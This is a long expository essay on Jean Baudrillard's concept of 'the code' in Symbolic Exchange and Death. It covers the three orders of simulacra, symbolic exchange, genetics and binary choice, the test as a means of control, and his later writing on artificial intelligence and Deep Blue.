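# Jean Baudrillard on the Code, Cybernetics and the Digital in Symbolic Exchange and Death

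## The book and its three orders of simulacra

Jean Baudrillard (1929–2007) was a French sociologist and cultural theorist who taught at Nanterre, near Paris, from 1966 to 1987. He came to sociology after years of teaching German and translating playwrights such as Peter Weiss and Bertolt Brecht. In *Symbolic Exchange and Death* (1976), he argued that Western societies had entered a phase governed by "the code", a set of models and fixed oppositions that generates signs, goods and people's responses. He reached this claim through a history of what he called simulacra.

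A simulacrum is an artificial form that stands in for something real or natural, or that no longer has an original. The idea goes back to Plato. As Genosko recounts in *Baudrillard and Signs* (1994), Plato distinguished a true likeness, which shares in the Idea of the thing it copies, from a semblance, which only seems to. Baudrillard made the idea historical. In his account, both the kind of simulacrum and what people take to be the real thing behind it change from one period to the next.

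### How the book came about and how English readers met it

Baudrillard's first two books, *The System of Objects* (1968) and *The Consumer Society* (1970), dealt with consumption. Marx had distinguished a commodity's use value, what it is good for, from its exchange value, what it fetches on the market. Baudrillard added sign value, the prestige or style that a purchase displays. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jean Baudrillard*, these early works still fit within a Marxist criticism of capitalism and can be read as a supplement to it. *The Mirror of Production* (1973) can't be read that way, because in it he accused Marxism of putting production at the centre of every society and so copying capitalism's picture of itself.

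Baudrillard had already described the symbolic in *For a Critique of the Political Economy of the Sign* (1972), where he compared two rings. A wedding ring stands for one couple's bond and is meant to last as long as the bond does. An ordinary ring is an accessory, and its wearer can own several and change them with the fashion. He called the wedding ring symbolic, while the ordinary ring is a sign in a system of signs. *Symbolic Exchange and Death* sets symbolic relations against every system of value.

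Gallimard published the book in Paris in 1976. Iain Hamilton Grant's English translation followed only in 1993, with a revised edition in 2017. Before the translation, parts of the book had appeared in journals in 1981, and the New York publisher Semiotext(e) had included a version of the simulacra chapter in the collection *Simulations* in 1983. Genosko (2007) describes this as a reception "running in reverse", since the fullest statements of the theory reached English readers after Baudrillard had become famous and his work had provoked disputes. In their introduction to the 2017 edition, Mike Gane and Nicholas Gane complain that commentators focus on the simulacra chapter and that many critics seem to have read little else.

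Someone who reads only that chapter gets the sequence of simulacra without the theory of value that is supposed to drive it, and without symbolic exchange, the standpoint from which Baudrillard attacks the whole sequence. Such a reader can easily mistake his description of a society of simulation for an endorsement, which Genosko considers the most damaging mistake in the reception of his work. But readers are not entirely to blame. Even Mike Gane, a sympathetic commentator, wrote in 1993 that the opening chapter is largely "unsupported by any burden of evidence".

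### Two sides of value

The opening chapter begins with a comparison between words and money that Baudrillard takes from Ferdinand de Saussure, the Swiss founder of structural linguistics. On this view, a coin has value in two ways. Its owner can exchange it for a real good, such as a loaf of bread, and it also stands in a fixed relation to other coins, so that one ten-franc piece equals two fives. Similarly, the word "warm" refers to something in the world, but how much it covers depends on its neighbours "hot" and "cool". Baudrillard calls the first kind of value functional and the second structural.

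He then maps Marx's two kinds of value onto Saussure's account of language. Use value, the functional side, corresponds to what a word designates, and exchange value, the structural side, to the word's relations with other words. In the period he calls classical, the two sides are linked, and the structural side serves the functional one. People trade goods so that someone can eventually use them, and they combine words in order to talk about something. He claims that the two sides have since separated. Terms still relate to one another, but nothing outside the system determines their value.

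Marx had already described exchange value coming to dominate use value. Baudrillard says in a note that the new phase differs because nothing fixes values any longer, whereas Marx's market still fixed them through equivalence, the exchange of one amount of labour for an equal amount.

Baudrillard's handiest example is money that is no longer tied to gold. He was writing five years after the United States stopped converting dollars into gold. The example only partly supports his argument, because a floating currency has no fixed anchor but can still buy bread, and money's ability to buy goods is what had supposedly disappeared.

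From this history he draws three laws of value, a law of value being the rule that fixes what things and signs are worth. Under the natural law, wealth comes from God or from the land, and people receive it more than they make it. He finds this view as late as the Physiocrats, the eighteenth-century French economists who traced wealth to agriculture. Under the market law, labour produces value and measures it. Under the structural law, a term's worth lies only in its relations to the other terms. Each law goes with one order of simulacra:

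| Order | Period | Dominant form | Law of value | Typical examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Renaissance to Industrial Revolution | Counterfeit | Natural | Stucco, the automaton |
| Second | Industrial era | Production | Market | The robot, the series |
| Third | The present (1976) | Simulation | Structural | The genetic code, the test |

The table simplifies Baudrillard's argument. He wonders whether the natural law counts as a law of value at all, since nobody could calculate with it. Each order also preserves the previous one as a sort of phantom, as market economics kept "nature" alive under the name of use value. He admits that the market and structural laws still conflict, and points to hospitals, where the drive to control death clashes with the cost of long-term care. Later summaries often list a fourth, "fractal" order, which he added only in *The Transparency of Evil* (1990).

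### The counterfeit

Baudrillard begins before the first order, with feudal and caste societies, where signs of rank are few and a prohibition restricts the use of each. Everyone can tell what a garment or an emblem means because only certain people may wear it. Mixing the signs is a serious offence against the order of things, and fashion cannot exist. Each sign also carries binding obligations between castes, clans or persons. Baudrillard says nobody should long for this world, which he calls "a brutal hierarchy", because the clarity of its signs was part of its cruelty.

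In the Renaissance, the rising middle class breaks the monopoly on signs of distinction. These signs multiply according to demand, and any class can compete for them. Baudrillard calls this the age of the counterfeit, a term he uses for more than the forging of particular objects. Once anyone can display a sign, it no longer obliges anybody to anything, so it gets its authority by appearing to refer to nature or the real world. In his account, the idea of a neutral reality to which signs refer is therefore a product of the first order and came later than obligation between people.

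Baudrillard's favourite illustration is stucco, the plaster that covers the inside of Baroque churches and palaces. Stucco can imitate velvet curtains, wooden cornices or the curves of a body, and it turns them all into one substance, much as money turns all goods into prices. He connects this with the Jesuits of the Counter-Reformation, who wanted to reunite a divided Christendom under a single doctrine and built schools and an organisation to do it. He sees the single material and the single doctrine as parts of the same project of control. He makes this connection by analogy and offers no evidence of a causal link between the use of stucco and Jesuit politics.

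The oddest case is a modern one, that of Camille Renault, an old cook in the Ardennes known for his elaborate cakes, who set about remaking the world in reinforced concrete. He cast chairs, sewing machines and a whole orchestra, complete with violins. His concrete sheep had real wool, and a concrete boar had a real boar's skull inside it. For Baudrillard, Renault does what the stucco builders did, keeping the forms of things but replacing what they are made of. The counterfeit works only on substance and form, not on relations or structures.

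### The robot and the series

Two artificial beings mark the passage from the first order to the second. The automaton, an eighteenth-century clockwork figure, imitates a person. It has courtly manners and may even play draughts, and its whole interest lies in how it compares with a human being. If the likeness were perfect, people would have to ask whether they themselves needed a soul. Baudrillard describes an automaton so lifelike that the illusionist on stage with it adopted the jerky movements of a machine. The audience could then still tell them apart, though with the roles reversed.

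The robot, whose name comes from the Czech word for forced labour, does not raise this puzzle. The automaton resembled a human being, whereas the robot is equivalent to one in the work it does and need not look like anyone. Automata were rare marvels, but robots and machines multiply, and Baudrillard says people do too once industry gives them the status of machines.

The machines produce objects in a series, meaning two or more identical objects, none of which is the original or a copy of another. The objects are interchangeable, and Baudrillard adds that the workers who make them are too.

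Baudrillard's most surprising thesis, that production itself is a simulacrum, comes from the series. He argues that the loss of the original precedes industrial production and makes it possible, whereas economists and Marxists treat production as the basic process from which the rest of social life follows. A market that equates goods by the labour in them needs interchangeable goods, and goods become interchangeable only when nobody asks any more which one is the original. Production is then one episode in the history of simulacra, in which technology makes endless identical things, and he thinks it less ambitious than the theatrical age before it.

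He draws support from Walter Benjamin, the German critic who wrote "The Work of Art in the Age of Mechanical Reproduction". As Baudrillard reads him, Benjamin saw that reproduction takes over production and changes its aims and the status of both product and maker. Benjamin showed this for photography and film, arts that depended on reproduction from the start. Baudrillard also credits him and the Canadian media theorist Marshall McLuhan with treating technology as a medium that shapes meaning, whereas Marx had treated it as a productive force. On this view, the fact that two identical books exist matters more than what they say or the labour that went into them.

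Baudrillard gives little argument for the step from Benjamin's cases to the general thesis. He writes only that "today we know" all material production belongs to the same sphere. Reproducibility plausibly changes what a photograph is, but a tractor ploughs the same field however many identical tractors exist, and its ploughing does not depend on its place among signs. This objection does not affect the weaker claim that mass production needs interchangeable things and tends to make interchangeable people. But the claim that production is fundamentally an episode in the order of signs needs more argument than he gives.

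### Gift and counter-gift

Baudrillard opposes symbolic exchange to all three orders. He takes the idea largely from the French anthropologist Marcel Mauss, for whom, in Genosko's summary, gift-giving involves obligations to give, to receive and to repay. A gift in this sense is a challenge, because whoever accepts it must answer with a counter-gift or lose face.

Baudrillard rejects the idea of the gift as free generosity, which he calls a modern myth. He argues that someone who gives what the other side cannot return gains power over them, and that only a counter-gift cancels that power. He calls this cancellation reversibility and holds that no system of value can absorb it. Applying the theory to employment, he says that capital gives work, whereas Marxists say that it takes labour from the worker. He points to the German word for employer, *Arbeitgeber*, literally "work-giver". In his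 account, wages then settle the exchange before the worker can make any real return. He sees the same form in broadcast media, which deliver messages that the audience cannot answer.

Baudrillard's fullest positive example comes from Robert Jaulin's ethnography of initiation among the Sara of Chad. The priests "kill" the young candidates, the ancestors swallow them, and they are born again into the care of ritual parents. Death stops being a biological fact and becomes something the living and the dead give and return. This is what he means when he defines the symbolic as "an act of exchange and a social relation".

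Commentators differ over where Baudrillard's concept of symbolic exchange comes from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces it to Georges Bataille, who thought waste and expenditure more basic to human life than utility, and who took as his model the sun, which gives energy without receiving any in return. This fits *Symbolic Exchange and Death* (1976) poorly, because Baudrillard argues there that power comes from giving without return. He is closer to Mauss on this point.

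Other objections are more serious than those about ancestry. Genosko observes that Baudrillard attributes symbolic exchange to pre-capitalist societies without much ethnographic detail, and one initiation rite is thin support for a claim about all of them. The political implications are worse. Baudrillard concludes that if power consists in granting people their lives, the only adequate counter-gift is death, and he uses hostage-taking as his example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds sinister implications here in an era of suicide bombings. In a note to the preface, Baudrillard says that by death he means a form, never the real event that befalls a body. But he cannot maintain that distinction in his pages on hostages, because the argument there depends on the terrorists' physical deaths.

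In the third order, simulation, things come from a model as small variations on it, and signs are exchanged for one another and no longer for anything real.

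## What Baudrillard means by the code: DNA, binary choice and the test

Rival brands show how small the variations between third-order things can be. In *Early Baudrillard*, the media theorist Shapiro gives the examples of Coke and Pepsi, McDonald's and Burger King, and the formulaic episodes of a television series. A buyer who picks Pepsi picks it over Coke, and the choice means little outside that pair. According to Baudrillard, makers now design things from the start to be reproduced and varied, so the model comes before any particular object.

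In his chapter on fashion, Baudrillard explains why prices can't distinguish clothes in the way fashion does. We can use prices to compare two coats by amount, but not by what it means to wear one this year and the other next year. He argues that fashion relies on models for differences of that kind.

In Baudrillard's first books, "the code" had a narrower sense. Genosko describes it as a cultural code that gives objects their value as signs of social standing. That code only ranked goods, whereas the code in *Symbolic Exchange and Death* (1976) also generates them.

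### Why zero and one

Baudrillard opens his account of the code by quoting Marshall McLuhan on Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, the seventeenth-century philosopher and mathematician who worked out binary arithmetic. According to McLuhan, Leibniz saw the binary system as an image of creation, in which 1 stood for God, 0 stood for nothing, and the two together were enough to make everything else. Baudrillard turns this into a mock creed for the third order: "Digitality is its metaphysical principle (Leibniz's God), and DNA is its prophet."

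Baudrillard never explains why the basic difference should have exactly two terms, but a reason follows from the structural law of value. A term has value only by differing from other terms, so a single term repeated for ever would have none, and two is the smallest number that works. In a passage on contemporary painting, he describes the stable form of the code as "minimal difference", just enough to sustain "the fiction of meaning". Larger systems branch out from pairs.

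At this point the units stop being signs in the ordinary sense. People could interpret a courtier's velvet and could at least see what a factory product was for, but nobody interprets a single bit. Baudrillard compares the code to a black box, a device engineers know only by its inputs and outputs. He also puns on "cell", running together prison, electronic, party and living cells, because in each case somebody is looking for the smallest unit from which to build the rest. The pun is good, but his move from computers to biology relies heavily on it.

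### Control by prediction

Rulers and revolutionaries used to control people through goals. Those who spoke for a goal, such as salvation, progress or the classless society, could demand obedience until it was reached. In the third order, Baudrillard argues, prediction replaces goals as the means of control. Planners estimate how people will respond, offer them options, record their responses and adjust the next offer. This loop is feedback, the central idea of cybernetics. The mathematician Norbert Wiener launched cybernetics, the study of control and communication, in a 1948 book.

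Baudrillard calls the new order indeterminate, even though it aims at absolute control. He means that any single outcome can be left to chance as long as the range of outcomes is fixed. A genetic mutation and a shopper's choice of detergent are both random in this way.

The propaganda and hard-sell advertising of the 1930s drilled people by repetition, as Ivan Pavlov had conditioned his dogs. Third-order control instead needs people to join in, preferably with pleasure. Baudrillard mocks projects such as a breast-shaped Centre for Sexual Leisure, whose "pulsating ambience" was meant to bring euphoria to workers of all classes.

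An engineer would object that feedback still needs a goal, since somebody has to set a thermostat's temperature. Baudrillard's own administrative example also depends on goals. The Planning, Programming and Budgeting System, which the US Defense Department adopted in the 1960s, required officials to state their objectives before they compared ways of reaching them. His partial answer is that the goal moves from the end of the process to the beginning, where the designers build it into the programme and nobody argues about it any more. He found this idea of a purpose fixed in advance in molecular biology.

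### The biologists' case

DNA is a chain made from four kinds of chemical unit, called bases. A cell copies stretches of it into RNA and reads the copy three bases at a time. Each group of three, called a codon, either specifies one of the twenty amino acids that make up proteins or marks the end of the protein. In *Variations sur l'insignifiant génétique*, the communication scholar Bardini (2004) recounts how biologists began to work out what each codon specifies in 1961 and completed the table in 1966. The table is the same for nearly all living things.

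The French biologist Jacques Monod drew philosophical conclusions from the genetic code in *Chance and Necessity* (1970). He argued that the apparent purpose of organisms, such as eyes for seeing and wings for flying, is already present in their DNA, where chance mutations alter it and natural selection keeps the versions that work. Philosophers had long explained it instead by some aim towards which nature was moving. Monod's position is strong because it accounts for the look of design without a designer, through a mechanism that people can investigate in a laboratory.

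Thomas Sebeok, an American scholar of semiotics, the study of signs, extended the claim to all communication. In a passage that Baudrillard quotes, Sebeok observes that DNA stores and copies information, and that a tiny amount of energy carrying information can control much larger flows of energy and matter. Animal signals and human language arose later, in organisms that this process had built. Sebeok therefore regards the genetic code as the most basic sign system and the prototype of all others.

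The linguist Roman Jakobson made as strong a claim as Sebeok. In a 1967 discussion on French television with the biologists François Jacob and Philippe L'Héritier and the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss, he said that molecular genetics and language had "the same architecture", a hierarchy in which small units combine into larger ones. Bardini reports that L'Héritier and Lévi-Strauss had reservations.

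### Biology as an alibi

Baudrillard contests no particular finding in genetics. His charge is that people who want to run society by programme need the programme to look natural, and molecules serve this purpose better than God or progress now can. He places Monod in a line that runs from the Jesuits, with their single doctrine for the whole world, through Leibniz to Herbert Spencer, the Victorian philosopher who described society as an organism. Monod is the "strict theologian" of the molecule, and the sociologist Edgar Morin is its ecstatic supporter, for whom DNA equals Adonai, a Hebrew name of God. (The joke works only in French, where DNA is *ADN*.)

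Baudrillard takes his evidence from Monod himself. Monod accuses Plato, Hegel and Marx of building systems to justify political views they already held, but exempts science on the grounds that it assumes only objectivity. Soon afterwards, Monod wonders whether the constants and symmetries of science are fictions that rest on a conventional principle of identity, then appeals to physics, in which two atoms in the same state are absolutely identical. Baudrillard asks whether identity is a convention or a fact, and concludes that science defines things in advance and then finds that they fit the definition.

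Monod does seem to waver, but this conclusion is too strong. In 1961 Marshall Nirenberg and Heinrich Matthaei added RNA containing only the base uracil to an extract of bacterial cells, and the extract produced a protein chain made only of the amino acid phenylalanine. Their question limited the possible answers, but nothing in it favoured phenylalanine over the other nineteen amino acids. Baudrillard could still reply that anyone who asks which amino acid a sequence stands for has already decided to treat the cell as a reader of code.

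The history of biology gives this reply some support. Bardini, who draws on the historian Lily Kay's *Who Wrote the Book of Life?* (2000), finds that molecular biologists did not talk of "information", "programmes" or "texts" until about 1955. Cybernetics had no direct part in founding the field. The biologist Max Delbrück, whom the cyberneticians invited to one of their conferences, thought the discussion "vacuous in the extreme". When biologists did adopt the vocabulary, they changed its meaning. Claude Shannon, the American engineer who founded information theory, used "information" to measure how improbable a message was, regardless of its meaning, while Francis Crick, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, used the word for the exact order of the bases or amino acids. Henry Quastler, who tried to apply Shannon's theory strictly to living things, reported in 1956 that it had led to no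 new facts.

Kay concluded that the "code" was a metaphor and the link between DNA and proteins only a correlation. The geneticist Richard Lewontin, reviewing her book, accepted much of her case against the metaphors but rejected the claim about correlation, because the DNA sequence comes first and a causal mechanism leads from it to the protein. Bardini adds that the word "code" isn't exclusive to telecommunications engineers, so biologists can use it without meaning what Shannon meant. Kay's history therefore supports Baudrillard's suspicion that biologists took their language from the communications culture around them, but gives no reason to think that they were drafting a plan for society.

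Baudrillard's position can be read in two ways. Sometimes he writes as if a code really governed human beings from inside, with a molecule whose signals "irradiate us" and a programme in every cell. Elsewhere he treats the biology as a cover for power, and says it remains to be seen "whether DNA is itself a myth". On the first reading, he would agree with Monod about the facts and only regret them. The second fits better with the rest of the book. In a note he attacks Lévi-Strauss for finding binary structures in every human mind, arguing that they are only "our own code" projected onto other peoples. He could hardly make that complaint if he believed such structures were present in every human cell.

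The most defensible version of Baudrillard's argument is that modern institutions work through models, fixed options and feedback, and that the appeal to DNA makes this arrangement look inevitable. But on this version, the evidence that society runs on a code has to come from society, not from DNA.

### The question and its answer

Baudrillard finds the code in the test, his term for any exchange in which the question fixes the possible answers in advance. Personality quizzes and aptitude tests are obvious cases, and opinion polls and elections are his largest ones. He had laid the groundwork for the idea in his 1972 essay "Requiem for the Media". Genosko explains in the lecture *Jean Baudrillard's Critique of Jakobson's Model of Communication* that Baudrillard denied feedback was a real response, because broadcasters build it into their own system and so answer their own questions.

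Baudrillard links this to the origin of the word "control". The French *contrôle* comes from *contre-rôle*, a duplicate register that officials used to check an account. In his view, every answer people give to a test is already in the register.

Baudrillard borrows a good deal from Walter Benjamin's essay on mechanical reproduction. A stage actor can adjust to the audience during a performance, but a film actor performs in fragments for a camera and a group of experts. Benjamin likened film acting to a vocational aptitude test, in which candidates show isolated skills to an examiner. Cinema audiences then take the camera's position and test the actor as well. Baudrillard adds that the images also test the audience, because they come too fast for contemplation and allow only an instant yes or no.

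McLuhan called television a tactile medium because its picture was so coarse that viewers had to complete it. By touch he meant an interplay of the senses more than contact with the skin. Baudrillard likens watching it to a perpetual inkblot test. He also moves from "tactile" to "tactical", because he thinks the media probe their audiences with short stimuli until they can locate and control them.

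The title of this part of the book, "The Tactile and the Digital", may contain another pun. The French adjective *digital* traditionally refers to the fingers, as in *empreinte digitale*, a fingerprint, and the usual French word for digital technology is now *numérique*. In English, the word suggests only computers. Iain Hamilton Grant's translation also suggests computers elsewhere, when it compares the genetic code to a jump in a "floppy disk" and people to "VDUs", or computer screens. Grant gives the French for "VDUs", *cellules de lecture*, literally "reading cells", and uses that phrase himself a few pages later. "Floppy disk" may also be his update. *Disque* can also mean a gramophone record, and a *cellule* can be the pickup that plays it, so the original image may have been a needle stuck on a record. Either way, these two terms don't prove that Baudrillard had personal computers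 in mind in 1976.

Baudrillard makes a stranger claim about the modern object: "it doesn't serve you, it tests you". He means roughly that goods now come in ranges, so a shopper has to choose, and the seller learns from the choice what kind of shopper this is and what to offer next. Sellers plausibly do test people this way, but it doesn't follow that objects have stopped serving anyone, since a washing machine chosen from twelve near-identical models still cleans its owner's clothes.

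Baudrillard's central example is Michel Tort's 1974 book on the intelligence quotient. Tort calls IQ an artifact, meaning that the test intervenes in what it measures and that nobody can afterwards separate what the testers discovered from what their technique produced. This supports Baudrillard well, but he also quotes a sentence from Tort that doesn't. In it, Tort says that the question alone does not determine the response, which also depends on how people understand the question and what they guess the examiner wants. Someone who guesses and plays along is following a strategy. Baudrillard half concedes this later, when he says that people who give their questioners exactly the expected reply are taking a kind of revenge.

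Information theory limits what Baudrillard can claim. Bardini quotes the mathematician Warren Weaver's remark that information concerns what you could say more than what you do say. A reply that the questioner could predict with certainty would carry no information, and a control system that received only such replies would have nothing to adjust to. So Baudrillard can't claim both that feedback works and that questions settle their own answers. He can claim that the questioner sets the range of possible answers and the respondent chooses within it. This weaker claim is enough for a theory of control, because whoever writes the options can leave out important ones.

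### How well the genetics fits

The simplest objection is that DNA isn't binary. It has four bases, which in groups of three give 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 codons. A defender of Baudrillard can correctly answer that two yes-or-no questions are enough to identify a base, and six to identify a codon, but such questions can also identify any letter of the alphabet or any key on a piano. The defender can therefore keep the idea that the genetic code consists of separate units, but has to give up any special role for zero and one.

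A less obvious but more serious problem is that codons don't behave like the terms of the structural law, which relate only to one another. Each codon corresponds to something outside the sequence, an amino acid, through the causal mechanism that Lewontin insisted on. Several codons can also specify the same amino acid, so some differences between codons don't change the protein. The genetic code looks more like a dictionary with synonyms than a floating currency. Baudrillard's best defence is the second reading, under which he needs to show only that people use DNA as an emblem of the social code, whether or not it makes a good one.

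Feedback also doesn't have to be digital. The governor on a steam engine responds continuously to speed. Monod and Jacob's work on gene regulation described a protein that attaches to DNA and reduces a gene's activity, and this kind of control can work by degrees. But Baudrillard is interested in societies, where much of the feedback does arrive as separate choices because institutions collect it through ballots, questionnaires and purchases. A different form of consultation could do without the yes-or-no format.

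Sebeok was more cautious than his role in the book suggests. He calls the unified view of language and life, for the moment, "only a useful and provisional analogy". Baudrillard quotes this sentence and, a few lines later, announces that the outline of the new strategic model has emerged. But Sebeok had also just written that the genetic code "must be considered" the most basic sign network, so he hedged and overreached in the same passage. Jakobson was inconsistent too. As Bardini points out, he used an architectural metaphor to deny that the biologists were using a metaphor. Baudrillard can fairly say that an analogy may shape research and planning long before anyone has shown it to be true.

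### A term without a definition

In one chapter, Baudrillard uses "the code" to refer to DNA, binary choice, the models behind consumer goods and the system of power as a whole. O'Mahoney (2012) documents how loosely he used the word across his career. Its use is rare in his first book, prominent through the 1970s and declines from *Seduction* (1979) onwards. The word has no entry in *Passwords*, his later guide to his vocabulary. O'Mahoney cites the historian Mark Poster's complaint that Baudrillard "never adequately defines" it.

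O'Mahoney suggests Pierre Klossowski's 1969 book on Nietzsche as a source for Baudrillard's "code". In that book, the "code of everyday signs" is the shared language that lets people communicate but falsifies their deeper impulses. The evidence is circumstantial. Baudrillard admired Klossowski, but O'Mahoney grants that a writer could arrive at this figurative use of "code" without any source. The two ideas also differ, because Klossowski's code distorts impulses that existed before it, whereas Baudrillard's produces the options from which people choose.

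The term is better defined by what escapes it. The Baudrillard scholar William Pawlett, whom O'Mahoney quotes, says that only symbolic exchange can challenge the code. Baudrillard's modern example is the graffiti that covered New York's subway trains in 1972. Young people wrote invented names taken from comics, such as SUPERKOOL, often with a street number. The names carried no decodable message, and the writers passed them around within their groups as signs of belonging. Baudrillard contrasts them with the city's subsidised murals, which brightened the walls without changing anything.

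This suggests a working definition in which an exchange belongs to the code if one side supplies all the terms in which the other can reply. A tick-box questionnaire qualifies, but an ordinary conversation doesn't. Many cases fall in between, such as an exam that ends with an essay question or a shop with a complaints desk, so the definition makes the code a matter of degree. Baudrillard claimed that a single code runs through cells, shops and governments, which is much harder to defend.

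## From the code of 1976 to the later essays on artificial intelligence

Computers appear in *Symbolic Exchange and Death* (1976) mostly as office equipment. Baudrillard takes his best image of them from the New York skyline. The older skyscrapers were built to surpass one another in height, and together they looked like a pyramid. The newer ones stand side by side like the columns of a graph, so he says the emblem of capitalism has passed "from the pyramid to the punch card", the stiff card on which offices stored data as patterns of holes. The twin towers of the World Trade Center, which opened in 1973, go furthest in this direction, because neither was built to surpass the other.

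Elsewhere he mentions computing only in passing. He uses the Pentagon's programmed budgeting as his example of a genetic code for society, and he calls two-party politics a "transistorised political machine" that needs a trickle of public opinion to keep running. In the section called "Labour", he discusses flexitime, retraining and Californian plans for computer work at home, and writes that everyone must now be a terminal of the system, "an insignificant terminal, but a term none the less". His argument depends on the pun between "terminal", a point where a network ends, and "term", the unit of the structural law of value.

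None of these machines thinks. One section of the book shares its title with "The Nine Billion Names of God", Arthur C. Clarke's 1953 story about Tibetan monks who hire a computer to print every possible name of God. The stars go out when the computer finishes, but all it has done is work through a list faster than the monks could. Baudrillard comes closer to machine intelligence in his pages on IQ, where he says tests reduce intelligence to the "capacity to produce contrasting reactions to an increasing range of appropriate stimuli". A computer could have met that definition in 1976, but Baudrillard is writing there about what tests do to people.

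In Baudrillard's scheme, the automaton belongs to the first order and the robot to the second, but the third has no artificial being of its own. This may be because, in his theory, only the model matters in the third order, and anything that comes from it is just another variation.

### From the social code to the clone

The clone fills this gap better than the computer, and the 1976 book already comes close to the idea of cloning. In "The Hyperrealism of Simulations", Baudrillard describes a photograph of twin sisters in which each body duplicates the other, and the viewer can only look back and forth between them. He connects such series with single-celled protozoa, which reproduce by dividing, and wonders whether death might return sexual beings to that way of reproducing.

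Baudrillard kept writing about the genetic code after he had largely stopped using the term "the code". O'Mahoney finds several pages on the genetic code in *Seduction* (1979) but only one use of "the code" for a system of everyday signs. There Baudrillard links the code to cycles of obligation like those Mauss described, which he had treated as its opposite in 1976. O'Mahoney thinks Baudrillard gave up "the code" and "symbolic exchange" together. Baudrillard felt that readers did not understand "symbolic exchange" and replaced it with "seduction", which left him little need for a word he had used mainly to name what symbolic exchange opposed. Pawlett conjectures that "the code" tied him too closely to the critical theory he was leaving behind.

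In *Simulacra and Simulation* (1981), Baudrillard called the operation of simulation "nuclear and genetic". He wrote that the real now comes from "miniaturized cells, matrices, and memory banks, models of control", which can reproduce it any number of times. He put computer storage next to living cells, much as he had done before, but he was now asking how the real itself gets made, whereas in 1976 he had mainly asked how institutions control people's responses.

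The same book contains an essay on human cloning, "Clone Story". Cloning makes the genetic code more than an emblem of social control, because somebody could use it to make people. A clone is produced from a model, the donor's genome, whereas the automaton imitated a person and the robot replaced a worker. Clones don't fit the third order perfectly, since the donor is an original in the ordinary sense, and third-order things are not supposed to have one. Identical twins are natural clones too, and nobody has trouble treating them as two people.

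In *The Transparency of Evil* (1990), Baudrillard added a fractal stage of value after the natural, market and structural ones. A fractal is a shape whose parts repeat the pattern of the whole at every scale. In this stage, value has no point of reference and spreads from each thing to its neighbours. Under the structural law, a term had to differ from other terms in a fixed system. Without that requirement, it is hard to say what "value" still means, and the code no longer organises the latest stage of his history.

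*The Transparency of Evil* also includes "Xerox and Infinity", one of his few essays directly about artificial intelligence. Bran Nicol and Emmanuelle Fantin, who have written a new biography of him, summarize his view in an essay that also appeared in The Week (2025). On their account, he saw AI as a mental prosthesis that could exorcise our humanity, and as a renunciation of freedom. The images of prosthesis and exorcism both concern what people do to themselves, whether replacing a faculty or driving out something they want gone.

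### Kasparov and Deep Blue

Baudrillard was more specific about Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played two six-game matches against the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. Kasparov lost the first game in 1996 but won that match, then lost the rematch in 1997. Genosko (2017), in *How to Lose to a Chess Playing Computer According to Jean Baudrillard*, follows Baudrillard's response through the essay "Deep Blue or the Computer's Melancholia" and some pages of *Impossible Exchange* (1999).

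In the essay, Baudrillard argues that Deep Blue speaks only "the language of calculation" and is condemned always to play at full strength. Kasparov has other languages, and can play below his best or even, as he said himself, "without thinking". Baudrillard advises human beings to become "technically incorrect", since anyone who tries to out-calculate a calculator is competing on the machine's own terms and will lose. He also finds the fear of defeat odd, because people built the machine and its victory is therefore "a mark of our power, though we cannot bear this either".

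Genosko traces this praise of weakness to *For a Critique of the Political Economy of the Sign* (1972). There Baudrillard discusses the film *The Loneliness of the Long-Distance Runner*, whose hero, a boy in a rehabilitation centre, deliberately loses a race so that the institution can't share the glory. Baudrillard adds that a runner who won every time would violate the law of exchange, and that the community might eventually have to suppress him. The defence against Deep Blue therefore comes from ideas about games and gifts that Baudrillard held before he gave the code its full role.

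Most experts shared his confidence in Kasparov and expected him to score at least four of the six points, according to *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, an account of the rematch. After the defeat, Baudrillard said that the players had changed places. Kasparov had turned himself into a calculating machine, while IBM's programmers had taught the computer to "play against its own calculating nature". The computer had passed over an obvious move for one that brought no immediate advantage, and Kasparov couldn't understand how. He accused the programmers of hiding human experts behind the machine. The Turk, an eighteenth-century chess automaton, had worked this way, with a player concealed in its cabinet.

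Kasparov later gave some support to the first half of this reversal when he observed, in *The Chess Master and the Computer* (The New York Review of Books, 2010), that "humans today are starting to play more like computers".

Baudrillard's claims about what the computer couldn't do have held up badly. Chess programs on sale well before 1996 let their owners choose a weaker level, so machines could already play below full strength. A program can also give up an obvious gain through calculation, if it looks further ahead or puts more weight on position. Genosko adds the case of HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which plays a slightly inferior move to set a trap. Murray Campbell, a member of the Deep Blue team, took this as a sign of sophisticated, human-style play. HAL's move is weak evidence about machines, though, because the film-makers copied the moves from a game that two people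 played in 1913.

A machine confined to a programme can still be inventive. In March 2016 AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a mistake to expert commentators, and AlphaGo estimated that a human player would choose it about one time in ten thousand. Go players later admired the move for its originality.

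By 1999 Baudrillard had moved to a position that no achievement by a computer could refute. "The inhuman can mimic the human to perfection, without ceasing to be inhuman", he wrote, and he recommended leaving technical intelligence to the machines and fighting "on the terrain of thought", where nobody wins or loses. But he can't use this position to show that machines lack thought, because he no longer says what thought would enable anyone to do.

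### Continuity or break

These essays arguably apply the theory of 1976 to a new object. Shapiro makes the strongest claim for continuity in *The Third Order of Simulacra*. He says that Baudrillard saw the genetic and digital codes as the most accomplished forms of the third order, and that the consumer society, with its tiny standard differences, already resembled the later logic of programming. The media theorist Alexander Galloway also finds Baudrillard's vocabulary well suited to digitization, but he treats play and games as central to that vocabulary, which fits the chess essays better.

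Baudrillard's later essays on artificial intelligence parallel his 1976 account of the code. In Symbolic Exchange and Death, the question fixes the range of answers, much as Deep Blue's programme later fixes the range of its moves. Baudrillard calls Kasparov a player and the computer merely an operator, which recalls his earlier description of signs that function without meaning anything. The idea of the person as a terminal also returns, now as someone who "thinks because he is thought".

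Labour is a stronger link. In the 1976 section on labour, Baudrillard quotes Marx on how machinery absorbs the knowledge and skill of "the social brain" and then confronts the worker as a power that rules him. Marx called the past work stored in machines dead labour. Genosko describes some chess programs as "congealed models" of Kasparov's own play, so Kasparov was partly playing against his own stored work. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, fit Marx's description even better, because companies train them on enormous amounts of text that other people wrote.

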